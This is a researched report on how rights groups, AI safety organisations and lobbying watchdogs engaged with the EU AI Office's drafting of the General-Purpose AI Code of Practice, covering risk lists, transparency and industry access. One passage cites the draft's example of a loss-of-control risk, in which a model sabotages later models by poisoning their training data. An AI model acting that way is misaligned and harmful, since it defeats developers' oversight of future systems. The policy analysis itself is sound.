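# Civil society and AI safety organisations' engagement with the European AI Office

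## The AI Office, its Code of Practice and the groups that took part

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. Between July 2024 and July 2025 the Office ran the drafting of a Code of Practice for the companies that develop these models, which the Act calls providers. The Code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they meet the law. Rights groups, AI safety organisations and campaigners against corporate lobbying took part in the drafting or tried to influence it from outside. They disagreed about which dangers mattered most, and some complained that industry had better access than they did.

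### The Office and the duties it supervises

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024, before the AI Act, which the Office supervises, entered into force on 1 August. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, not a separate agency, and under the Act any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The founding decision gave the Office two jobs that can conflict: investigating possible infringements by providers, and supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI.

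The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units. Two have regulation or safety in their names, and the others cover research, innovation policy, health and "societal good". In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

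The law has two tiers of duties. The European Commission's official text of *Article 53* lists four that apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider that releases a model openly, including its weights, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

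Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets an upper tier of obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission is reviewing this threshold. In its response to the Code's third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, estimated that only 5 to 15 companies reach the threshold at any one time.

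The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Much of the later argument over the Code was about how to read this definition. Readers who focus on "high-impact capabilities" will think of weapons and loss of control, while those who focus on "fundamental rights" will think of discrimination and privacy.

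### Why a voluntary Code

EU product-safety law usually states duties in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standardisation bodies write. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. No standard existed for general-purpose AI, and the duties were due to apply on 2 August 2025, so the Code served as a stopgap. The European Commission (2024) explained in its call for participants that providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a standard is available, or may show compliance by other adequate means.

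The Code is voluntary, but a provider that declines to sign must still meet the underlying duties and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they keep to the Code, which is more predictable and means less paperwork. This gave the text far more weight than its legal status suggests, which is why organisations with a handful of staff spent months commenting on it.

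The law gave those organisations a weak claim to take part. Under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, the Office "may invite" providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, industry, academia and others "may support the process". The preamble is no firmer, since under *Recital 116* the Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society. The Office's founding decision had already made a similar distinction, with standing forums for providers and "regular consultation" for a long list of others. Under Article 56 the Office should also aim for codes that take due account of the interests of all parties, "including affected persons", but this aim concerns a code's content and gives nobody a right to help draft it.

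### The drafting, step by step

The process was more open than the law required. The Office at first leaned towards a closed procedure but opened it after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

On 30 July 2024 the Office launched a public consultation, which ran until 18 September, and a call for people to join the drafting, which closed on 25 August. The consultation received 427 responses. CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies that took part, relayed figures showing that 32% of respondents came from industry, 25% were rightsholders, 16% came from civil society and 13% came from academia. That is roughly 70 responses from civil society and nearly 140 from industry.

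The call was open to providers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts. The Office checked eligibility, and everyone it admitted joined a plenary and could choose one or more of four working groups, as the European Commission set out in the call. All the meetings took place online. The groups divided the Act's duties like this:

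- Working Group 1: transparency and copyright, for all providers
- Working Group 2: identifying and assessing systemic risks
- Working Group 3: technical measures against systemic risks
- Working Group 4: governance measures against systemic risks, meaning how a provider organises itself to manage them

Three of the four groups, in other words, worked on rules for a dozen or so companies.

Thirteen independent experts led the groups as chairs and vice-chairs. The Office appointed them from among applicants, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, as reasons for choosing them. The draft's citation, under Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, names all thirteen. Among them were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, and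 Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The thirteen wrote the text, and the published procedure gave participants no vote on it. Participants could speak in the meetings, put questions to the chairs, answer the chairs' polls and send written comments. The chairs also met the model providers in separate workshops closed to the other participants.

After a kick-off plenary on 30 September, the drafting went through three rounds.

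The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024. The working groups met the following week, and written comments were due by noon on 28 November, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs received 354 written comments.

The second draft followed on 19 December. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) gave 15 January as the deadline for comments, so the consultation ran over Christmas. The working groups held five meetings, one each day from 13 to 17 January, so an organisation that wanted to follow every group had a meeting every day that week. The meetings on governance and copyright took place after the deadline for comments.

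The third draft was due in mid-February and came out on 11 March 2025. It had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 only for those whose models carry systemic risk. Comments closed on 30 March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) also announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. At least one workshop with civil society took place, since BEUC, the umbrella body of Europe's consumer organisations, thanked the chairs for it in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

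The Code missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025). The final version appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties took effect. It was the fourth version, with 40 measures in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The chairs published nothing between the third draft and the final one, so a group that objected to the draft in March had to wait until July for a public text showing how its objection had been handled.

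The Office and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, published their assessment that the Code was adequate on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

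### How many took part

Published counts of the participants run from about 400 to more than 1,400. They mostly count different things.

The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts attendance at the online kick-off at "nearly 1,000", the earliest official figure and the one most accounts repeat. With the second and third drafts, the Commission cited "around 1000 stakeholders", including Member State representatives and observers. Two official counts came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), gives "over 1,000 stakeholders". The Office's closing message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and more than 1,600 feedback responses.

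The most likely explanation is that 1,000 was the size of the plenary at the start and 1,400 was the total number of people involved by the end. However, Marcelin and Apraxine count nearly 1,400 participants in the first round of drafting. Either way, 1,400 is the better figure for the process as a whole, and 1,000 for the number of participants at the start.

The figure of about 400 organisations matches none of the official counts of participants. It could be a count of organisations, where the official figures count people, or it could be the 427 consultation responses mislabelled. Such mix-ups do happen. CEPIC's account of the consultation mentions 427 respondents in one paragraph and "over 1,000 written submissions" in another. Without a source for the figure of 400, it is better not to use it.

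Sources also differ on the number of meetings. The closing message gives 18 working group meetings and plenaries "with all stakeholder categories", while the Commission's questions and answers refer to 40 workshops. The figure of 18 matches three rounds of six meetings like the one in January 2025, when Working Group 1 met twice, the other three groups met once each, and a summary plenary followed. If the 40 includes those 18, more than half of the sessions were for selected participants: providers, Member States or, late in the process, civil society. The Commission says the 1,600 responses came from three rounds of comment. The first draft drew 354, so the second and third must have drawn over 600 each on average, which means interest rose as the text became more settled.

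None of these totals is broken down by type of participant. The consultation's percentages are the closest guide to the balance between industry and civil society.

### The organisations and their places in the drafting

The non-commercial groups fall roughly into three camps, though several organisations sit between them.

Digital rights groups work mainly on fundamental rights in technology. CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes its purpose as upholding human rights in technology policy and sent detailed comments on the first draft. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of digital rights groups across Europe. AlgorithmWatch, based in Berlin and Zurich, investigates how automated decisions affect people. ARTICLE 19 defends freedom of expression internationally, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law works on the legal conditions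 for civic life.

AI safety organisations concentrate on severe risks from advanced AI. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, which Uuk describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* as a non-profit working to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks" from transformative technologies through grants, education and policy work. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance. SaferAI, a French non-profit, specialises in how companies measure and manage the risks of their models.

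Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, track corporate influence on policy. They were more concerned about who had met with the Code's drafters than about the wording of any measure in it.

The evidence on who had places in the working groups is patchy and comes mostly from what organisations have published about themselves. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group based in Washington, gives the clearest statement, saying that it was a member of Working Groups 1, 2 and 4. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large AI companies, contributed to all four. The Dutch organisation ALLAI addressed its comments on the first draft to Working Groups 2, 3 and 4, and its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that its representative Catelijne Muller presented its views there several times.

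Other organisations certainly or very probably took part, but it is not known in which group. The chairs invited written comments on the first draft only from plenary participants and observers, so CDT Europe's submission suggests that it was one of them. Further evidence comes from a joint letter of March 2025. The copy on the website of a children's rights group, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), is titled as a letter "on behalf of Civil Society participants" in the Code. The signatories listed in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) include CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the Ada Lovelace Institute and, on the safety side, The Future Society and the think tank Pour Demain.

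EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute did not sign the letter. No public record found so far places AlgorithmWatch, SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute in a working group, and EDRi's role in the drafting is not established either. This is only weak evidence that they did not take part, because well over a thousand people did and few of their employers wrote about it. A member of a working group could also have declined to sign the letter. The Future of Life Institute does publish a newsletter on the AI Act's progress every two weeks, but this did not require a place in a working group.

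## What rights groups and AI safety groups asked of the Code

Digital rights groups wanted the Code to make providers look for harms that AI models already cause, above all discrimination, privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. AI safety organisations wanted providers to set limits on dangerous capabilities in advance, let outsiders test their models and report serious incidents. The two sets of demands rarely conflicted, and some organisations backed both. The sharpest dispute was between the rights groups and the chairs over which risks providers would have to assess.

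### The rights groups' case

The fullest statement of this case is CDT Europe's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), published a week after the third draft. The group's main demand was to put risks to fundamental rights on the Code's list of systemic risks that providers must assess. This mattered because the third draft required providers to define levels of severity, known as risk tiers, for each listed risk and to say which tier would be unacceptable. The tiers were optional for other risks.

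CDT Europe had two more specific complaints. The first was that independent assessors had to examine only the risks a provider had itself identified, so no outsider would check for discrimination if the provider had overlooked it. The second was that providers had to document how they screened their training data for bias and child sexual abuse material, but did not have to share that documentation with the companies building products on the model. Those companies would then have to find and fix any such problems themselves.

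CDT Europe wanted the Code to identify risks by the scale of their effects, whether or not they came from a new capability. Its reasoning was that a flaw in a model that many products are built on can appear in all of them.

Child sexual abuse material is probably the rights groups' best example. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) pointed out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the training data of some popular models contains such material, so the models could reproduce it. Researchers found it in LAION-5B, a large image dataset, only because the dataset was open. Most training data is closed, so often only the provider can check it. The argument is hard to rebut, because a company that builds an app on someone else's model cannot remove the material from data it has no access to.

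Other groups asked for firmer wording and more outside scrutiny. CAIDP wanted "signatories commit to" wherever the draft had "signatories are encouraged". WITNESS, a human rights organisation, recalled in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it had objected in March to a retreat from third-party evaluation and to a definition of systemic risk that providers could easily get around. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, criticised the third draft's list of risks in *EU AI Act* and favoured regular updates to the Code so that companies could concentrate on more immediate concerns.

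### The safety organisations' case

The requests that The Future Society, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute made are harder to document. The best evidence is indirect and consists of a letter that two safety organisations signed and what people in the field praised in the final text. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos of SaferAI called the final text very comprehensive on risk management, mentioning incident reporting in particular. He also valued its focus on outcomes because it left companies room to innovate. None of this evidence shows what the Future of Life Institute wanted from the drafts.

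The argument for thresholds is that a company with a finished model has strong commercial reasons to judge its risks tolerable, so it should write down beforehand what would make them intolerable. The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, gave two examples of models in the unacceptable tier. For cyber offence, the example was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state agency, for no more than human experts would cost. For loss of control, it was a model that sabotages later models by poisoning their training data.

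The third draft was also a setback for advocates of strict thresholds. The chairs dropped the fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models and the second draft's request that companies define their tiers, where possible, on a scale comparable across companies. Without a common scale, two companies can both promise to stay below an unacceptable tier and mean quite different things by it.

Rights groups and AI safety groups both favoured external assessment. CDT Europe welcomed the third draft's requirement of an independent assessment before a model goes on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute regretted the narrower range of risks but was pleased that providers would find it harder to exempt themselves from outside scrutiny. Incident reporting also served the aims of both groups. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical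 infrastructure that their model may have caused, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health or a violation of fundamental rights.

### What happened to discrimination

In December 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed five risks that providers had to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The discrimination risk concerned models that feed into high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people, or that pass illegal patterns on to many products, but it did not include deliberate misuse.

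Even then, the list did not include privacy violations, child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Providers only had to consider these when looking for further risks. Discrimination was therefore the only one of the rights groups' main concerns that was firmly on the list. Its position was weaker than it looked, because the chairs attributed discrimination to model "propensities" (tendencies in a model's behaviour), whereas they described manipulation as specific to high-impact capabilities.

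In March the chairs narrowed the list to risks specific to those capabilities. They kept four of the five risks and moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which also included privacy and abuse images. They called the risks they had removed serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act, data protection law and the EU's laws on digital services and markets dealt with them better.

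A provider still had to select a risk from the appendix for assessment if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Critics who called the assessment of these risks optional or voluntary were therefore overstating slightly. But providers judged both conditions themselves, and the chairs had just used the second one to remove discrimination from the list, so a provider could reasonably conclude that discrimination did not meet it.

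The third draft seems to have received far more responses than the earlier ones. The chairs counted 336 written responses to the second draft, which leaves about 900 of the Commission's total for the third.

The final Code partly restores the coverage of discrimination. Providers must draw up their own list of possible systemic risks, starting from five types named in the AI Act, including risks to fundamental rights. In doing so, they must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The text published by the European Commission also adds a new source of risk, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

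The final Code still specifies only four risks as systemic, the same four as in the March draft. Any other risk counts only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, a condition the Code now calls an essential characteristic of systemic risk. A provider therefore has to look for discrimination but may still decide that any it finds is not a systemic risk. ALLAI, which had pressed for a broader list, praised the final text for no longer treating fundamental rights as secondary. That is true of how providers must look for risks, but not of how they decide which ones are systemic.

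### The joint letter of March 2025

Commissioner Virkkunen received two letters in late March in response to the third draft. The first came from lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act, including the European Parliament's rapporteur and a representative of the Spanish presidency of the Council. They argued that the chairs had confused two questions: which models fall into the upper tier, and which risks their providers must assess. High-impact capabilities help to decide the first, but once a model is in the upper tier, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights. They urged Virkkunen to reject the Code, if necessary, should it fail to reflect this.

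Sixteen organisations and individuals then sent the joint letter, which the 5Rights Foundation published. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed it alongside the rights groups, so at least some safety groups thought that discrimination and abuse images belonged on the list. The absence of SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute is weak evidence that they disagreed, because EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, which both care about discrimination, did not sign either.

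The signatories warned that providers would choose their risks instead of investigating them, and could refuse to tell companies building on their models about any risk the providers had not selected. They also warned that the Code would make a poor template for the harmonised standard that is supposed to follow it. They suspected that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign.

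Most of the letter went to answering three defences of the third draft.

The first was consistency with what companies already do. The chairs wrote in their explainer, as quoted by the signatories, that they wanted to keep compliance simple and so built on an approach to safety that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. The signatories were clearly right on this point, because existing practice can show that a measure is workable but not that the law requires nothing more.

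Next came the argument that such harms arise in finished products, and that the companies making those products should deal with them. The signatories answered that the AI Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties other companies have. CDT Europe had already gone through the laws that the chairs were relying on and found gaps in each:

- **The rest of the AI Act.** A model with systemic risk can end up in a product that the Act does not class as high-risk, in which case most of its protections for rights fall away. Its fundamental rights impact assessment binds public authorities but only some private companies.
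- **Data protection law.** Whether it applies to a given model depends on whether the model is anonymous, which regulators decide case by case.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of risks to rights.

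CDT Europe is convincing about the gaps, but that does not settle how much a model provider can find out by itself. Whether a model discriminates in hiring depends partly on how an employer uses it, and the same is true of the second draft's own example of automated decisions. The argument for acting at the level of the model is much stronger for abuse material in training data.

The last and most important defence was a legal one, based on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition requires such a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The chairs took this to exclude any risk that ordinary models also pose, however serious. The signatories replied that a risk can also be systemic because of a model's reach.

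The wording of the definition favours the chairs' reading. Reach and fundamental rights appear in it, but as reasons why a risk has a significant impact on the EU market. A risk must meet that condition and also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The context favours the rights groups. Recital 110, which explains the definition, names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks that models could pose. This language comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI, according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues. The Act also counts infringements of fundamental rights law among the serious incidents that providers must report, and it would be odd to make them report such harms without first looking for them. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier because of its number of users. If such a model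 has no frontier capabilities, the chairs' filter leaves its provider with very little to assess, which makes it hard to see why the Act allows the designation.

None of this quite overcomes the definition. A recital can guide how an article is read but cannot overrule it, and negotiators' later recollections carry less weight than the text they wrote.

CDT Europe also tried to argue on the chairs' own terms, citing research in which larger language models became more prejudiced against African American English even as they got better at understanding it. If that holds for the most advanced models, some discrimination grows with capability. But smaller models discriminate too, so the problem is not specific to more capable models.

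In *Code of Practice*, Zacherl (2025) published a statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter, himself included, held to their view. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition, and suggested that the Commission use its enforcement priorities to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

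### What providers have to publish

The second draft would have required providers to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with sensitive parts removed. The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The chairs said they made the change to align with the AI Act, while acknowledging that publishing such documents was already common in the industry. CDT Europe objected that non-disclosure had become the default.

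On 7 July 2025, three days before the final Code appeared, a group of civil society organisations and academics issued a public statement. They asked for more public transparency, especially about providers' risk-management documents, and argued that the AI Act's provisions and principles fully supported this, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). The Act's principles support their case better than its provisions, which expressly require providers to publish a summary of their training content but not their risk assessments.

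The final Code gives these groups little. According to Zacherl's copy of the text, providers commit to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary", while the full reports go to the AI Office. The Transparency chapter is no more demanding. It requires providers to publish contact details so that the AI Office and companies building on the model can request information, and encourages them to consider making some of the documentation public. CAIDP had complained in March that providers had to disclose only contact details.

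### Verdicts on the final Code

Partnership on AI was among the most satisfied groups. It found most of its recommendations in the final text and welcomed the wider range of risks, though it wanted more guidance on publication and on external evaluation, including legal protection for evaluators. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would push developers towards measurably safer practices.

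Opinions differed on how much the Code adds to what companies already do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. ALLAI thought that it largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. Each has a point. The basic method, in which a company sets its own risk tiers and measures its models against them, comes from those companies, but the Code adds a duty to report to a regulator before release and within days of an incident.

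ALLAI objected mainly to the idea of "acceptable" systemic risk. Under the Code, each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. ALLAI regards all systemic risk as unacceptable and thinks companies should not be the ones to judge it. This conflicts with the safety organisations' approach, because a threshold makes sense only if some level of risk below it is acceptable. ALLAI also claimed, wrongly, that the Code requires no report on a specific model before deployment. Providers must send the AI Office such a report before they place a model on the market, as ALLAI explained earlier in the same document.

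ALLAI also worried, reasonably, about the exceptions to external assessment. Under the final Code, independent evaluators must test a model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or unless the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. To qualify for the first exception, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different risk scenario, but the provider itself decides whether the model meets these conditions. The older model also need not have gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the Code came out and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

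WITNESS found the final version more balanced than the drafts but overstated some of its requirements. It welcomed publicly accessible documentation of model architecture, but the Code only requires providers to give this information to companies building on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. WITNESS also praised mandatory third-party audits, although it had just regretted the lack of a robust requirement for third-party evaluation. The Code does require outside evaluation, subject to the two exceptions.

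Much of industry thought the drafts asked for too much. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, described some provisions as overly complex, inflexible or beyond the AI Act's requirements. The law firm Slaughter and May reported similar complaints from technology industry bodies, which found the external risk assessments "burdensome". It also noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. Most large providers still signed the final Code, which included external assessments. Meta refused, arguing that the Code could hold back AI innovation in Europe.

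## The dispute over industry's access to the drafting

While providers complained that the drafts were too demanding, lobbying watchdogs argued that the same companies had weakened the Code through better access to the people writing it. This argument comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025, between the third draft and the final text. The evidence that providers had better access is convincing, but it is much harder to establish whether that access changed the Code.

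### What the investigators found

The investigators interviewed people who had taken part in the drafting and analysed lobbying papers, some of them confidential. Some interviewees stayed anonymous, but several gave their names, and the European Writers' Council confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that two of its representatives were among them. None of the interviewees quoted was a chair or worked for a provider, and the Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the investigators by publication. The account is therefore stronger on what civil society and rightsholders experienced themselves than on what happened in meetings they could not attend.

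The most important of those meetings were the chairs' workshops with providers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, so the full list probably had a little over 30 names. It included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and European developers such as Mistral AI. The remaining 350 or so organisations in the process had no access to the workshops. According to the investigators' sources, the organisers had promised to circulate minutes but did not. The investigators put the number of approved organisations at nearly 400, which is probably the source of the 400 figure cited alongside the much higher official counts of participants.

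Everyone else met the chairs in plenaries and working groups, where there was little room for discussion. Participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that let others vote on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Sources said the Office sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, and Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said emojis were the only way to react to a speaker. Some participants, including Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, did speak, but they had to apply for a slot, sometimes before seeing the document under discussion.

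A voting tool favours whichever group is largest, and there were few providers, so the tool did not in itself favour industry. But participants had no full list of who was taking part, which made it harder for allies to find each other and vote together. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards.

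Short deadlines were hardest on small organisations, which often had only one or two people to follow the whole process. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. In a private complaint to Commissioner Virkkunen, the writers' council called the procedure rushed and "highly inappropriate".

Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible. This proved too pessimistic, since the final Code partly restored the coverage of fundamental rights. Still, civil society had not had the same chance as providers to argue with the chairs while the main decisions were open.

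### The replies of Google and the Commission

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the headcount, as some 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were companies. But participants had no vote on the text, so numbers mattered little, especially for companies that could talk to the chairs directly.

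Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about channels is wrong, because participants who were not providers had no access to the provider workshops. Whether providers were favoured depends on what counts as favouring, since the AI Act itself gives them a firmer place in the drafting.

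Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, which had signed the joint letter against the third draft, was more sympathetic to the Commission. He told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the Commission let civil society in, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return. The workshops also had a practical justification, because providers know things about their models that the drafters needed to learn. Neither argument justifies keeping the minutes from everyone else. Other participants could have used them to answer the providers' arguments without being in the room.

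Civil society groups also disagreed among themselves. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, reported that some groups alleged privileged access while others praised the process as open. Even some who praised it found its pace and the technical knowledge required a barrier. The commentary urged the AI Office to work with the Code's drafters on a public report about the process, covering which meetings should be open and how to handle corporate lobbying.

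A more serious charge followed on 30 June 2025, ten days before the final Code was published. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. No public draft had appeared since March, so a company with a later version could have asked for changes to wording that other participants had never seen. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society. Their backgrounds make the charge worth taking seriously, but it remains an allegation because they named no companies and cited no document.

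### Whether access changed the Code

The investigators' best example of industry influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft each sent EU member states a confidential paper arguing, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The third draft then moved discrimination off the risk list.

The two rivals used identical wording, so they were not giving independent opinions. The investigators concluded that the companies had coordinated, though both could also have copied from a trade association. The companies got the change they wanted in the third draft, but this does not prove that their requests caused it. The Act's definition of systemic risk gave the chairs a defensible legal reason for the change, so they could have made it without seeing either paper.

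Even if the papers persuaded the chairs, that would show that the companies' lobbying worked, not that the provider workshops had an effect. The companies sent the papers to national governments, and any rights group could also have written to those governments. Opening the workshops to everyone would not have stopped the companies from doing this.

The investigators' second example is copyright. Google and Microsoft objected that the earlier drafts would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. The third draft replaced "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. A source at an AI governance non-profit said that industry had resisted far more strongly on copyright than on external evaluation.

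Two changes in the companies' favour are less likely to be a coincidence than one. But the companies were not the only source of pressure. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would create no "extra burden". The US government also objected to the Code, but its letter became public only in late April, so its objections are more likely to explain changes to the final text than to the third draft.

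The companies also had leverage that did not depend on access. The Code was voluntary, and Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get them. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its leverage. It could adopt the Code through an implementing act, which would make the Code the official yardstick for compliance across the EU whether or not companies signed.

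Meta did not sign the code despite the concessions, though most other large providers did. Corporate pressure probably helped soften the third draft, but companies' threat not to sign is at least as plausible an explanation as the closed workshops.

### Staying or leaving

Civil society groups had to decide whether to stay in a process they considered unfair. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, walked out. It had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information produced by language models, which it saw as threats to the public's right to reliable information.

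Others stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them. One representative, who asked the investigators for anonymity, said that by staying, the groups let the Commission "rubber stamp" the process, but that the minimum requirements might fall further if they left.

Civil society organisations had little leverage over the Commission in threatening to leave. The Commission may have needed their presence to make the Code look legitimate, and it cited the number of stakeholders when it presented the final text. But that number was over 1,000, and one organisation's exit barely changed it. A provider's threat to leave was far more powerful, because a code that no major provider signed would have failed.

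The case for staying has somewhat better support. The groups that remained could see drafts, comment on them and write to Virkkunen as participants, and the final Code moved partly in their direction on fundamental rights. As with Google and Microsoft, though, their requests did not necessarily cause the change. Members of the European Parliament had asked for much the same thing.

### Complaints to the European Ombudsman

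Watchdogs also filed three complaints with the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. She can recommend changes but cannot compel them. Only the first complaint was about how the AI Office ran the drafting of the Code.

**The consultants.** In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about three organisations that the Commission had hired to support the AI Office during the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The tender had ruled out "conflicting interests" that might harm performance of the contract, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The watchdogs had found commercial ties between all three and model providers:

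- Wavestone was helping French companies to adopt Microsoft's Copilot and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the Code.
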